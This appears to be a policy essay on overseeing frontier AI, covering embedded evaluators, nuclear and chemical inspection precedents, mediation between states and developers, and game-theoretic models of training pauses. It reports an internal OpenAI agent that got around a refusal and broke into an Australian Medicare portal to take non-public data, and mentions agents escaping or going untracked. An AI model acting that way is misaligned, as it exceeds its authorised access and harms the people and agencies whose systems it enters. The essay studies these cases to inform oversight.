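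OpenAI had also tried close access before the pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

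On 16 November the company named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a particular task:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
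- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI said that assessors would receive some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But they would have much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones'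 *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the teams and can choose which employees they interview.

Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An international body would probably want that check most. Anthropic has so far come closer to meeting the September pledge, though for only one evaluator.

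### Access that a company grants and access that a state owes

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently changed. Anthropic disputed that "significant control" described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Whatever the exact positions were, the terms depended on the companies, so they could change within three days and later be reversed.

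Under a treaty, the host state would have to give the other parties access and pass laws requiring its developers to provide it. A company could not shorten a review because the last one embarrassed it, or choose a friendlier evaluator, and every developer in the country would face the same terms. Scher and colleagues go further in their draft treaty. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. This would give the state a strong reason to make inspection work.

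Voluntary access has advantages too. METR's staff were inside Anthropic less than five weeks after Amodei's pledge, with office space and company hardware. The United States seems very unlikely to give a Chinese inspector the same access. Treaty access is likely to be narrower, because even the most suspicious government has to agree to every clause. Evaluators with voluntary access could study a model closely, while treaty inspectors check chips and confirm that the evaluators had the access they claimed.

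### What consent bought in nuclear and chemical inspection

The IAEA's standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, applies to states that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors check the accounts, measure the material and visit agreed points in declared facilities. The state can still make some choices, such as which inspectors to accept. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, as its agreement allowed.

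Iraq exposed the main weakness of these agreements. During the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre, while secret work on enriching uranium went on in other buildings there. The inspectors checked only what Iraq had agreed to, which was whether the declared material was still there. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

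The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its Board of Governors approved in 1997. States that accept it declare much more, including research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors may visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and may take environmental samples. The protocol also provides for managed access to protect commercial secrets. It is voluntary, but about 140 states have brought it into force. This suggests that an AI body could start with declared data centres and add wider access in a later agreement, although undeclared sites would go largely unexamined in the early years.

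North Korea's standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the inspectors' samples pointed to several operations. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste. A special inspection is an additional visit that the agency may request when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Although the right to request a special inspection did not get inspectors into the sites, the access that North Korea had already granted was enough to show that its declaration did not match the evidence.

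South Africa did the opposite that same month. President F. W. de Klerk revealed that his country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and his government gave inspectors far more access than its agreement required. The inspectors' conclusions were credible largely because of that cooperation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a stronger right on paper. They may carry out a challenge inspection anywhere in a party's territory, and that party may not refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. After the inspectors arrive in the country, the state has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter. An AI treaty that copied this rule would need to require that computer records be preserved from the moment of the request.

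No party had used the procedure by 2025, so nobody knows how it would work against a determined government. The convention's routine inspections have a better record. In July 2023 its inspectors confirmed that states had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and swab walls for traces that may reveal what a building once held. AI chips leave no comparable trace and, as Scher and Thiergart note, are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. The model itself is a file that can exist in several places at once. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking new chips from the factory onwards, since fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. That should be easier than monitoring the chemical industry, where thousands of plants handle substances that could go into weapons. But developers are getting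 better at training a model across several sites, so inspecting only the largest data centres will become less useful.

Inspectors could account for every chip-hour and still disagree about whether a model was dangerous. The IAEA looks for missing material, and it treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb. There is no equivalent threshold for a dangerous model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that evaluations also become less accurate as systems become more complex.

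Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, proposes a small UN evaluation unit. Developers would extend to it the voluntary agreements they already have with the British and American institutes. He takes hope from the IAEA, which existed by 1957 even though the rivalry between Washington and Moscow had seemed to rule out any arrangement in 1953. The unit would be a quick way to start, but access would still be voluntary.

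Nuclear inspections are a weaker precedent than they appear. The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements came more than a decade after its founding, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the United States, Russia or China to accept them. Those countries choose which civilian facilities to open to inspectors. An AI body that gave them the same exemption would have hardly any frontier training to review. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better political model, because the United States and China accepted the same duties as every other member. Even so, the American law that implements it lets the president deny an inspection on national security grounds.

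## How mediation over frontier AI would work

Two governments can accept the same inspection report and still disagree about whether a training run should go ahead. A mediator could then suggest a delay of a few weeks or another round of tests. Very few people have published proposals for mediation over AI training. Bremmer and Suleyman have suggested a third party between Washington and Beijing. The next closest proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, calls for developers to stop certain work when one of them finds a dangerous ability in a model. Neither proposal explains how a mediator would proceed.

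The procedure therefore has to come from other fields. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) is a short manual for mediators and governments, written mostly for armed conflicts. A more formal model is the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), based in Hong Kong. Representatives of more than 85 countries attended the signing of its founding convention there on 30 May 2025, according to *The Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed)*.

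### States, developers and the disputes between them

A mediator might deal with governments, companies or both, and the parties determine what an agreement can achieve.

| Parties | Example | Who must consent | Main limit on the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | One wants the other to delay a training run | Both governments | The host government needs legal power over its developer |
| A state and a foreign developer | The company's AI agent enters government computers | The government and the company | The company's home government may restrict what it shares |
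| Two developers | Each would pause if the other did | Both companies | Competition law |

IOMed's *Scope of Cases* covers disputes between states, between a state and a foreign company, and between private parties, but not on every subject. Member states may bring it "any issues of concern between them", which would include a training run that has not started. A dispute between a state and a foreign company must concern commerce or investment, and private parties must have a commercial relationship. But a government whose computers an AI agent has entered may have no contract with the agent's developer, and two rival developers may do no business with each other. The founding text of an AI body would need to include such cases expressly.

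By late November 2026 nineteen states had joined IOMed, including China, Kenya and Pakistan, according to IOMed's *Basic Documents*. The United States had not signed the convention. Non-members may use the organisation on terms set by its Governing Council, but the United States seems unlikely to take a dispute with China to a body based in Hong Kong. For the most important disputes, IOMed is more useful as a source of rules than as a place to mediate.

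### From the request to the follow-up

Suppose a company plans a training run in which AI agents will work for days with little supervision. A foreign government fears the agents could escape onto the internet and wants the host government to delay the run until independent experts have tested the containment.

The foreign government could begin with a formal request, which at IOMed goes to the Secretary-General, but it would probably do better to start privately. The United Nations guidance describes informal "talks-about-talks", in which the parties find out what mediation would involve before they commit to it. It also warns that some parties reject mediation because they see it as outside interference. A host government that would refuse a public request might still send an official to a private meeting.

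Both governments then have to consent, either in advance by treaty or once the dispute has arisen. Under the preamble to the IOMed convention, in a copy from the National Assembly of Serbia, joining does not by itself oblige a state to submit any particular dispute. Members may also exclude whole categories of dispute. Myanmar has excluded any matter it considers inappropriate for mediation, so its membership commits it to very little. A state that has made such a declaration can still accept mediation in a particular case.

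Consent can also be partial. The host government might agree to discuss containment but not the model's purpose, then agree to discuss more if the talks go well. It might withdraw its consent, perhaps because its defence ministry objects. The UN guidance therefore advises mediators to check from time to time whether they still have enough consent to continue.

If a dispute between two states involves a third, IOMed may not mediate without the third state's prior consent. This rule makes sense for a border that three countries share, but it could obstruct mediation over AI. A company may have its headquarters in one country, rent a data centre in another and buy chips from a third. If each of these countries counts as involved, any one of them could block the talks. An AI body should require consent only from states whose rights or duties the agreement would change.

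The parties also have to accept the mediator. Each IOMed member may name up to five of its nationals to a panel for disputes between states. Panelists need experience in diplomacy or international affairs and competence in a field such as law or finance, but they don't need to know about computing. The UN guidance recommends adding experts on the subject to the mediator's team. Under that guidance, a single lead mediator is preferable to several, because parties may otherwise shop around for the one who suits them.

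The parties next agree on written terms of reference, which cover the question, the participants, the treatment of confidential information and the mediator's freedom to propose solutions. The guidelines on mediating investment disputes from UNCITRAL (2024), the UN's trade law commission, are useful here, especially when one party is a company. They suggest that the parties choose a set of rules and agree on how long to mediate, allowing enough time for proper talks. At IOMed, the parties share the costs equally unless they agree otherwise.

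An 87-day run, like the one in the earlier inspection example, could end before a three-month mediation does. The mediator should therefore first seek a short standstill, perhaps thirty days, in which the company prepares the run but doesn't start it. The standstill should expire automatically so that the foreign government can't keep delaying the run by prolonging the talks. The UN guidance lets mediators suspend their work or withdraw if they think a party is negotiating in bad faith.

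The mediator meets each government separately and in confidence. The host might say that it could accept a delay of up to six weeks, because some of the chips will arrive late anyway. The foreign government might say that four weeks would be enough if its own experts could watch the tests. Neither wants the other to know its limit, since the host would then offer only four weeks and the foreign government would demand six. The mediator knows that any delay between four and six weeks could work, and can propose five without revealing either limit.

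The mediator drafts the proposal, and both sides suggest changes. The UN guidance recommends precise wording, so that the parties don't have to negotiate again when they carry out the agreement. If the text promised only "adequate containment", they would probably have to negotiate later over what counts as adequate. A better text would give the earliest starting date, list the networks that the agents may not reach, and state how many days the experts have for their tests. If the governments can't agree on what happens after a failed test, they can at least agree on a procedure for deciding it.

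If both governments accept the draft, they also choose its legal form, which could be a treaty or a political statement. The host government may need a new law or a contract with the company before it can keep its promise, so it should settle this before signing. The mediator can make acceptance easier by letting both governments claim credit for the result.

Under the UN guidance, people other than the mediator should preferably handle the follow-up, because the mediator's return might reopen the negotiation. Here, inspectors could confirm that the run had not started early and that the agents had no outside connection. The agreement should also name someone to settle disputes over its meaning, so that a network test that fails for an ordinary technical reason, for example, does not lead to a diplomatic crisis.

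### What a mediator can change

Political scientists have studied why parties fail to reach agreements that would benefit both of them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon observed that war is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they fail to reach it is that each side knows more about its own strength and determination than its opponent does, and has a motive to exaggerate them to get better terms. Another is that a side may be unable to make a credible commitment, because everyone can see that it will have a motive to break the agreement later.

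Both problems can arise in a race to train AI. A government may overstate how close its developers are to a breakthrough, or how little a delay would harm its rival. A mediator can help with such private information, as in the case of the four and six weeks. But a government that expects its rival to cheat needs inspections or consequences for cheating, and a mediator can only help negotiate those.

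To be useful, the mediator must also be believed, and Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that this is harder for an impartial mediator than people assume. Suppose the mediator tells the foreign government that the host will never accept more than four weeks. The government has reason to doubt this if the mediator cares only about reaching an agreement, because such a mediator might say it even if it were false, to encourage a concession. The government would be more likely to believe a mediator who was known to favour its side and did not want it to concede more than necessary.

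This conflicts with the United Nations guidance, which calls impartiality a cornerstone of mediation and warns that apparent bias can undermine the process. The two are partly compatible, because a mediator can treat both sides fairly while having closer ties to one of them. For AI, a mediation team could include a deputy whom each government trusts. But Kydd's objection matters most when the parties have only the mediator's word. Inspectors can count chips and check network connections, so a mediator with their results needs less personal credibility on those points than on a government's determination, which nobody can inspect in the same way.

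### A pause that both sides prefer

Two simple games show when a mediator's help would be enough. In each, two parties, A and B, decide at the same time whether to pause or to race. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's, and higher numbers are better. The payoffs are assumed.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both parties like a joint pause best, perhaps because they fear the model themselves. But a party that pauses alone gets nothing, while racing guarantees at least 2. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, A can expect

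pausing: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Pausing is at least as good for A as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or when p is at least 2/3. If A puts the chance at one half, it expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing, so it races even though both sides would prefer that both pause. At three-quarters, it expects 3 from pausing and 2.75 from racing, so it pauses. A mediator who raises A's estimate from one half to three-quarters therefore changes its decision without changing its preferences.

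A mediator can collect a signed promise to pause from each party and release the promises only when both have signed. Neither party then risks being the only one bound to pause. Once the promises are released, a party that expects the other to keep its promise does better by keeping its own, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

The economist Robert Aumann identified a weakness in such promises in 1990. A party that secretly intends to race also gains if the other pauses, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. It would therefore gladly sign, so its signature alone doesn't prove much. The promise is more convincing if breaking it carries a penalty, such as public exposure. If the penalty is 1, racing yields 1 + p, and the confidence a party needs that the other will pause falls from two-thirds to one-third. If the penalty is 2, a party that has signed never does better by racing. So even when both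 parties want a pause, the agreement should include a way for each to see whether the other has kept it.

### A pause that each side is tempted to break

The second game changes the numbers so that racing alone is the best outcome.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing gives A one point more whatever B does, so A races even if it trusts B to pause, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. A promise alone fails, even if the mediator releases both signatures together, because each party still gains by breaking its own.

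Repetition can help. Suppose the parties decide again in every round, everyone can see who raced, and one violation ends the pause for good. A party that breaks the pause gains 1 in that round but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Let w be the weight that it gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that the round after next counts for w², and so on. Keeping the pause is worthwhile if

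1 ≤ 2(w + w² + w³ + …) = 2w / (1 − w)

which means that w must be at least 1/3. Most governments plan far enough ahead to meet that condition, so the result looks encouraging.

It depends heavily on inspectors detecting violations. If they detect a violation with probability q in each round, the expected loss shrinks in proportion and w must be at least 1/(1 + 2q). The random inspections in the earlier example had about a 19% chance of finding a violation within a year, so if each round lasts a year, the next year must count for nearly three-quarters as much as the present one. A government facing an election or a military crisis may give the next year less weight than that.

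The pause lasts because a cheater expects to suffer later, when the other side races too. But if racing alone for one round puts A so far ahead that B can never catch up, B's response no longer hurts A. A gets 4 in every later round instead of 3, so it gains by cheating however patient it is. Even a chance of such a lead can be enough to end the pause. Suppose each violation is visible but has a probability L of producing a permanent lead. Compared with the pause, the cheater then gains 1 in later rounds with probability L and loses 2 otherwise, an average change of 3L − 2 per round. Once L reaches two-thirds, cheating no longer carries an average loss in later rounds, so the pause fails however patient the two sides are. If L is one half, the pause holds only if w is at least 2/3.

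This matters for frontier AI because some developers hope to use AI systems to develop the next ones faster. If that works well enough, a few months might produce a lasting lead. This is uncertain, but believing it is enough to tempt a government, or to make it fear that its rival is tempted.

A mediator could suggest shorter rounds, such as a pause that the parties renew every month. A cheater would then have less time to build a lead, and the parties would value the next month almost as much as the current one. But inspectors would have to work faster because they would also have less time to notice a violation.

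The hardest part of mediation in practice may be finding out whether each party prefers a joint pause to racing alone. A government that wants to race alone has a strong reason to claim that it prefers the pause. The mediator can ask each side privately what it would need to stop. A party that accepts intrusive checks on itself gives better evidence of its preferences than one that merely offers to sign an agreement, since a party planning to cheat would lose more from the checks.

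### The Medicare breach as a hypothetical case

An intrusion in Australia in June 2026 led to a dispute between a government and a foreign developer, which nobody mediated. Applying the procedure to it in hindsight shows where a mediator could have helped and where one would have come too late.

An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI later said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Most of the dates come from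 documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public address for reporting security problems. The responsible agency, Services Australia, noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

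Mediation could not have shortened the 83 days between the intrusion and the email, because Australia didn't know it had a dispute to bring to a mediator. OpenAI could have requested mediation after 12 August, but a phone call would have been quicker. The case is therefore a stronger argument for a duty to report incidents than for a mediator.

Mediation could have been useful from mid-September. In this hypothetical, Australia requests it as soon as its experts have confirmed the vulnerability, and OpenAI consents to keep the government's goodwill. They would probably choose their own mediator, supported by a security engineer, rather than go through IOMed, because Australia has not joined it and an intrusion by an AI agent is hard to describe as a commercial or investment dispute.

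Mediation could begin with the public announcement. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready, and a mediator could have arranged a common date within a day. The terms of reference would then cover the facts, future notifications and changes to OpenAI's agents. They should exclude criminal liability, which a government shouldn't trade away in private talks. They should also exclude copyright, on which Australia had already refused OpenAI and Anthropic special treatment, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends.

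In the confidential meetings, OpenAI could explain why it waited four weeks after recording the incident, and Australia could explain why its own systems had missed the intrusion, which Albanese wanted investigators to find out. Both explanations would be embarrassing in public but would help the two sides settle. A draft settlement might require OpenAI to call a named official within 48 hours of discovering an intrusion, preserve the agent's records and let Australian investigators question its engineers. OpenAI might also agree to stop an agent automatically when it tries to get around a refusal from a government website. If both sides signed, Australia's AI Safety Institute could check whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

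The real dispute moved in a similar direction without a mediator. By 29 September, OpenAI had apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new safeguards, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting.

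On 10 November the Australian government accepted all eighteen recommendations from its review. It plans a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Such a law would apply to every developer it covers, while a mediated settlement would bind only OpenAI. A settlement would have been most useful for changing training and testing in the United States, where Australian regulators have little authority but the company can act at once.

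One of the eighteen recommendations, a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model, could make later mediations harder. In the Medicare case, police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If the offence becomes law, a developer in the same position will ask whether prosecutors can use what it tells a mediator, and its lawyers may advise it to say nothing until it has an answer.

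### Coordination between developers

Developers could also be in a stag hunt. Two companies might each prefer to delay a dangerous type of training but fear losing customers if the other goes ahead. Exchanging conditional promises through a mediator could solve this, though competition law may forbid it.

The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to produce less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) surveys ways for AI developers to cooperate, including joint safety tests, exchanges of incident reports and an agreement to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold. It also examines legal concerns, including restrictions on output, the division of markets and the exchange of sensitive information. A pause is the form of cooperation most open to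 legal challenge, because its purpose is to stop competitors from developing something.

Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, since low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. They would have a better case for a short pause tied to a specific test result than for a general agreement on the pace of development, but even a short pause would carry some legal risk.

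The uncertainty may discourage lawful cooperation. Felstead notes that the two US competition authorities had joint guidelines recognising that competitors sometimes need to collaborate, but these represented their position only until 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead favours clearer guidance and legal protection for responsible collaboration.

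A mediator doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful, and if the mediator carries release dates or chip-buying plans from one company to another, a court may see the mediator as the hub of a conspiracy. The terms of reference should exclude prices, customers and product launches, and a competition lawyer should attend the meetings. The mediator could also limit what each company learns about the other, for example by telling them only that their conditions for a pause overlap.

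*Coordinated Pausing* describes a version in which developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. Rivals would have less need to discuss their plans, but they would still have agreed in advance to stop together. The companies could ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement. The letter wouldn't bind a private plaintiff or the European Commission, which enforces a similar prohibition.

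The safest route is for governments to require the pause, because each company would then be obeying a public rule instead of limiting competition by private agreement. Mediation between two states could produce such a rule for developers in both, if each government has the legal power to impose it.

### Keeping confidences from the reviewers

A body that both mediates disputes and reviews training runs would have conflicting tasks. Suppose a company tells the mediator that it lost track of several agents for two days. If the mediator's colleagues can send inspectors the next morning, the company will regret speaking openly, and other companies will be more careful about what they tell the mediator.

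Commercial mediation already has rules for handling what the parties disclose. Under UNCITRAL's 2018 model law, a party may give the mediator information on condition that it stays confidential. The other side may not use admissions or settlement proposals from the mediation as evidence in later proceedings. The mediator may not become the arbitrator in the same dispute unless the parties agree. But evidence that was otherwise admissible stays admissible even if it came up in the mediation. An AI body needs this last rule because a company could otherwise hide its records from inspectors by showing them to a mediator first.

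Some institutions combine review with mediation. The EU's European Labour Authority coordinates joint workplace inspections and also mediates between member states in disputes over cross-border work. Its board adopted revised mediation rules in May 2026, in *Decision No 06/2026* (2026). One body can therefore do both, although governments have fewer secrets to protect in a dispute over posted workers than in one over frontier AI. National offices that handle complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies also offer mediation, and some examine the complaint themselves if mediation fails. The prospect of a public finding may encourage a company to settle, but it also gives the company a reason to be guarded in what it says during mediation.

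The United Nations guidance supports a strict separation between mediators and reviewers. It advises mediators to avoid any association with punitive measures and to keep public criticism of the parties to a minimum. Reviewers often cannot follow that advice, because a finding that a developer's safeguards are inadequate is a public criticism and may lead to penalties. An official who signed such a finding could hardly chair confidential talks with the same developer soon afterwards.

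One body could still handle both review and mediation if its founding text kept them separate. The parties would choose a mediator for each case from outside the review staff, and the mediator would store notes where reviewers couldn't read them. The head of the body would learn that a mediation was taking place and how it ended, but not what anyone had said. Reviewers could keep working during the talks, but only with evidence they had obtained themselves.

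Information could move more freely from reviewers to mediators than the other way. Once both parties have seen a review's findings, the mediator can use them as a common set of facts. This is the main advantage of having review and mediation in one institution, since mediators without technical support would have to rely on the parties' own claims. The body should still avoid lending the same engineer to both teams. To keep them separate, a small body may have to borrow experts from universities or national testing institutes, because few people outside the companies understand frontier training well.

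Confidentiality also needs an exception for emergencies. If a mediator learns that an AI agent is still inside a hospital's network, the hospital must hear about it at once. The terms of reference should set out this exception before anyone speaks in confidence, and limit it to imminent and serious harm. Some developers will be less open as a result, but a government would probably never again trust a mediator who kept such a secret.

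## How mediation has performed in other international disputes

Nobody appears to have mediated a dispute over a training run, so evidence on what a mediator could achieve must come from other fields. Political scientists have compared international crises with and without mediators, and a few well-documented cases show how particular consent rules worked. Most of the crises they compared involved a risk of war, so they are an imperfect guide to a disagreement over a data centre.

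### Agreements in crises with and without a mediator

Much of the research on mediation uses the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of crises since 1918. An event qualifies as a crisis when leaders see a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and expect a higher chance of violence. Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) found in *Mediating International Crises* that crises with a mediator involved more compromise and more agreements, and tended to be followed by a lasting reduction in tension. Mediators took part in about 30% of the crises between 1918 and 1996, according to research by Wilkenfeld cited in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010).

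Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, estimated that mediated crises in the crisis database were 32 percentage points more likely to end in a formal agreement than unmediated ones. In SHERFACS, another database of disputes, the difference was only 11 points.

Neither figure shows the effect of mediation, because mediators do not enter disputes at random. Suppose there are 100 easy disputes, of which 60% end in agreement, and 100 hard ones, of which 20% do. Mediators take on 80 of the easy disputes and 20 of the hard ones, and have no effect on the outcomes. Agreement is still reached in 52 of the 100 mediated disputes (48 easy and 4 hard), compared with 28 of the 100 others (12 easy and 16 hard). The gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from which disputes were mediated. If the mediators had taken on mainly hard disputes, mediation would have appeared to make agreement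 less likely.

Beardsley gives an example of each error. Jimmy Carter's mediation at Camp David in 1978 can seem more decisive than it was, because Egypt and Israel had already learned from five wars how harmful fighting was, and President Sadat had travelled to Jerusalem the year before. Almost every mediator failed in the Congo war of 1998–2002, but that war involved seven states and several rebel groups, so those failures are weak evidence about mediation in general.

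When Beardsley allowed for the conditions in which mediation takes place, his estimates rose to 36 points in the crisis data and 43 in SHERFACS. Difficult disputes were mediated less often, but when they ended, they tended to end in a formal agreement, perhaps because the parties would not stop without one. The simple comparison had therefore understated the effect. Still, an estimate that moves from 11 to 43 depends heavily on the statistical model. Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, a review of the research on ending wars, concluded that a causal effect of mediation has been difficult to establish.

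Mediation also seems more likely to succeed when the mediator is a great power or otherwise strong. Such mediators tend to get the hardest cases, and once Beardsley accounted for this, their contribution to the chance of success in the SHERFACS data grew from 7 to 46 percentage points. The equivalent calculation for the crisis data relied on a correlation of exactly −1, which he called not believable, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. The result is discouraging for a dispute between Washington and Beijing, because no third party is strong enough to reward or threaten both.

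Mediators also made less progress in conflicts with many deaths. Beardsley saw this as a sign that some parties accept mediation to gain time. A developer or government could likewise accept mediation and keep training a model while diplomats talk, which is another reason to begin with a standstill.

### What the mediator knows

In the earlier example of the four and six weeks, each government told the mediator its real limit on a delay. But Fey and Ramsay point out that if the mediator will use that information to shape the deal, a government has the same reason to mislead the mediator as to mislead its rival. They proved that, under these conditions, a mediator who knows only what the parties say cannot achieve anything the parties could not achieve by talking directly.

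They then returned to the 688 disputes in SHERFACS, which an earlier researcher had used to show that mediation helps. They separated mediators who only carried information from those who did more, and found that the first group had no significant effect when they had no source of information of their own. The proof leaves out some practical advantages of mediation, such as bringing together governments that refuse to meet, but it weakens the case for a mediator who can offer only discretion.

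Robert Gates, an American official, visited India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis and gave both governments the results of US intelligence and war games, which indicated that neither would gain from a war. A mediator in a dispute over AI could similarly share inspectors' findings or the results of independent tests.

### Whether the agreements last

Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, studied crises from 1918 to 2001 and argued that mediation makes agreements easier to reach in the short run but can make them less durable. A mediator may sustain a deal with incentives that end when the mediator loses interest, while the parties' demands keep changing.

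Researchers disagree about which mediation methods have lasting effects. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, found that manipulation, the use of rewards and threats, was the most effective way to produce formal agreements. Facilitation, in which the mediator mainly helps the parties communicate, did the most to reduce tension over the long term. Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, re-examined the published evidence and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Crises with manipulative mediation were followed by considerably more stability than crises without a mediator, although the difference faded and lost statistical significance after several years. Lighter forms of mediation showed no clear link to later stability. In his reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), Beardsley accepted that lighter forms do less for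 stability than he had first found, but disputed other conclusions.

If a mediator's influence fades after several years, that is a serious problem for a peace treaty, but a pause in AI training might need to last only a few months and could end well before then. The more relevant danger is that new models change what each side wants during the pause.

Recent conditions are less favourable to mediation. It has become rarer, though more likely in crises with many participants, according to Beardsley, Quinn and Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Mediating complex crises*. Wilkenfeld and Quinn (2019), in *From Crisis Management to Conflict Resolution in Mediated International Crises*, looked at crises from 1990 to 2015 in which states acted through proxies, such as armed groups they supported. Their preliminary results put the probability of mediation at 69% with proxies and 35% without, but the probability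 of a formal agreement at 13% with proxies and 35% without. They also found that mediation helped calm crises within long-running conflicts during the Cold War, but saw no such benefit afterwards.

An AI company that trains a model for its own profit is not a proxy for its government, but a rival government may suspect that it is, especially if the company's agents have broken into foreign computers and nobody can say who ordered it. A mediator would then have to deal with both the company and its government, whose interests differ, much as mediators in these crises had to deal with armed groups as well as their patrons.

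### The Beagle Channel

Argentina and Chile agreed in 1971 to submit part of their southern boundary to binding arbitration under the British Crown. In 1977 the arbitrators gave Chile three small islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, and in January 1978 Argentina declared the award null. By December its armed forces were preparing to invade.

Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy, and Chile and Argentina accepted. The envoy, Cardinal Samoré, first addressed the military danger. On 8 January 1979 the two countries signed an agreement in Montevideo in which they asked the Pope to mediate, promised not to use force, and agreed to return gradually to the military situation of early 1977. The territorial dispute took much longer to settle. In December 1980 the Pope proposed that Chile keep the islands but share or give up much of the surrounding ocean. Chile accepted the proposal, but Argentina's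 military government never did.
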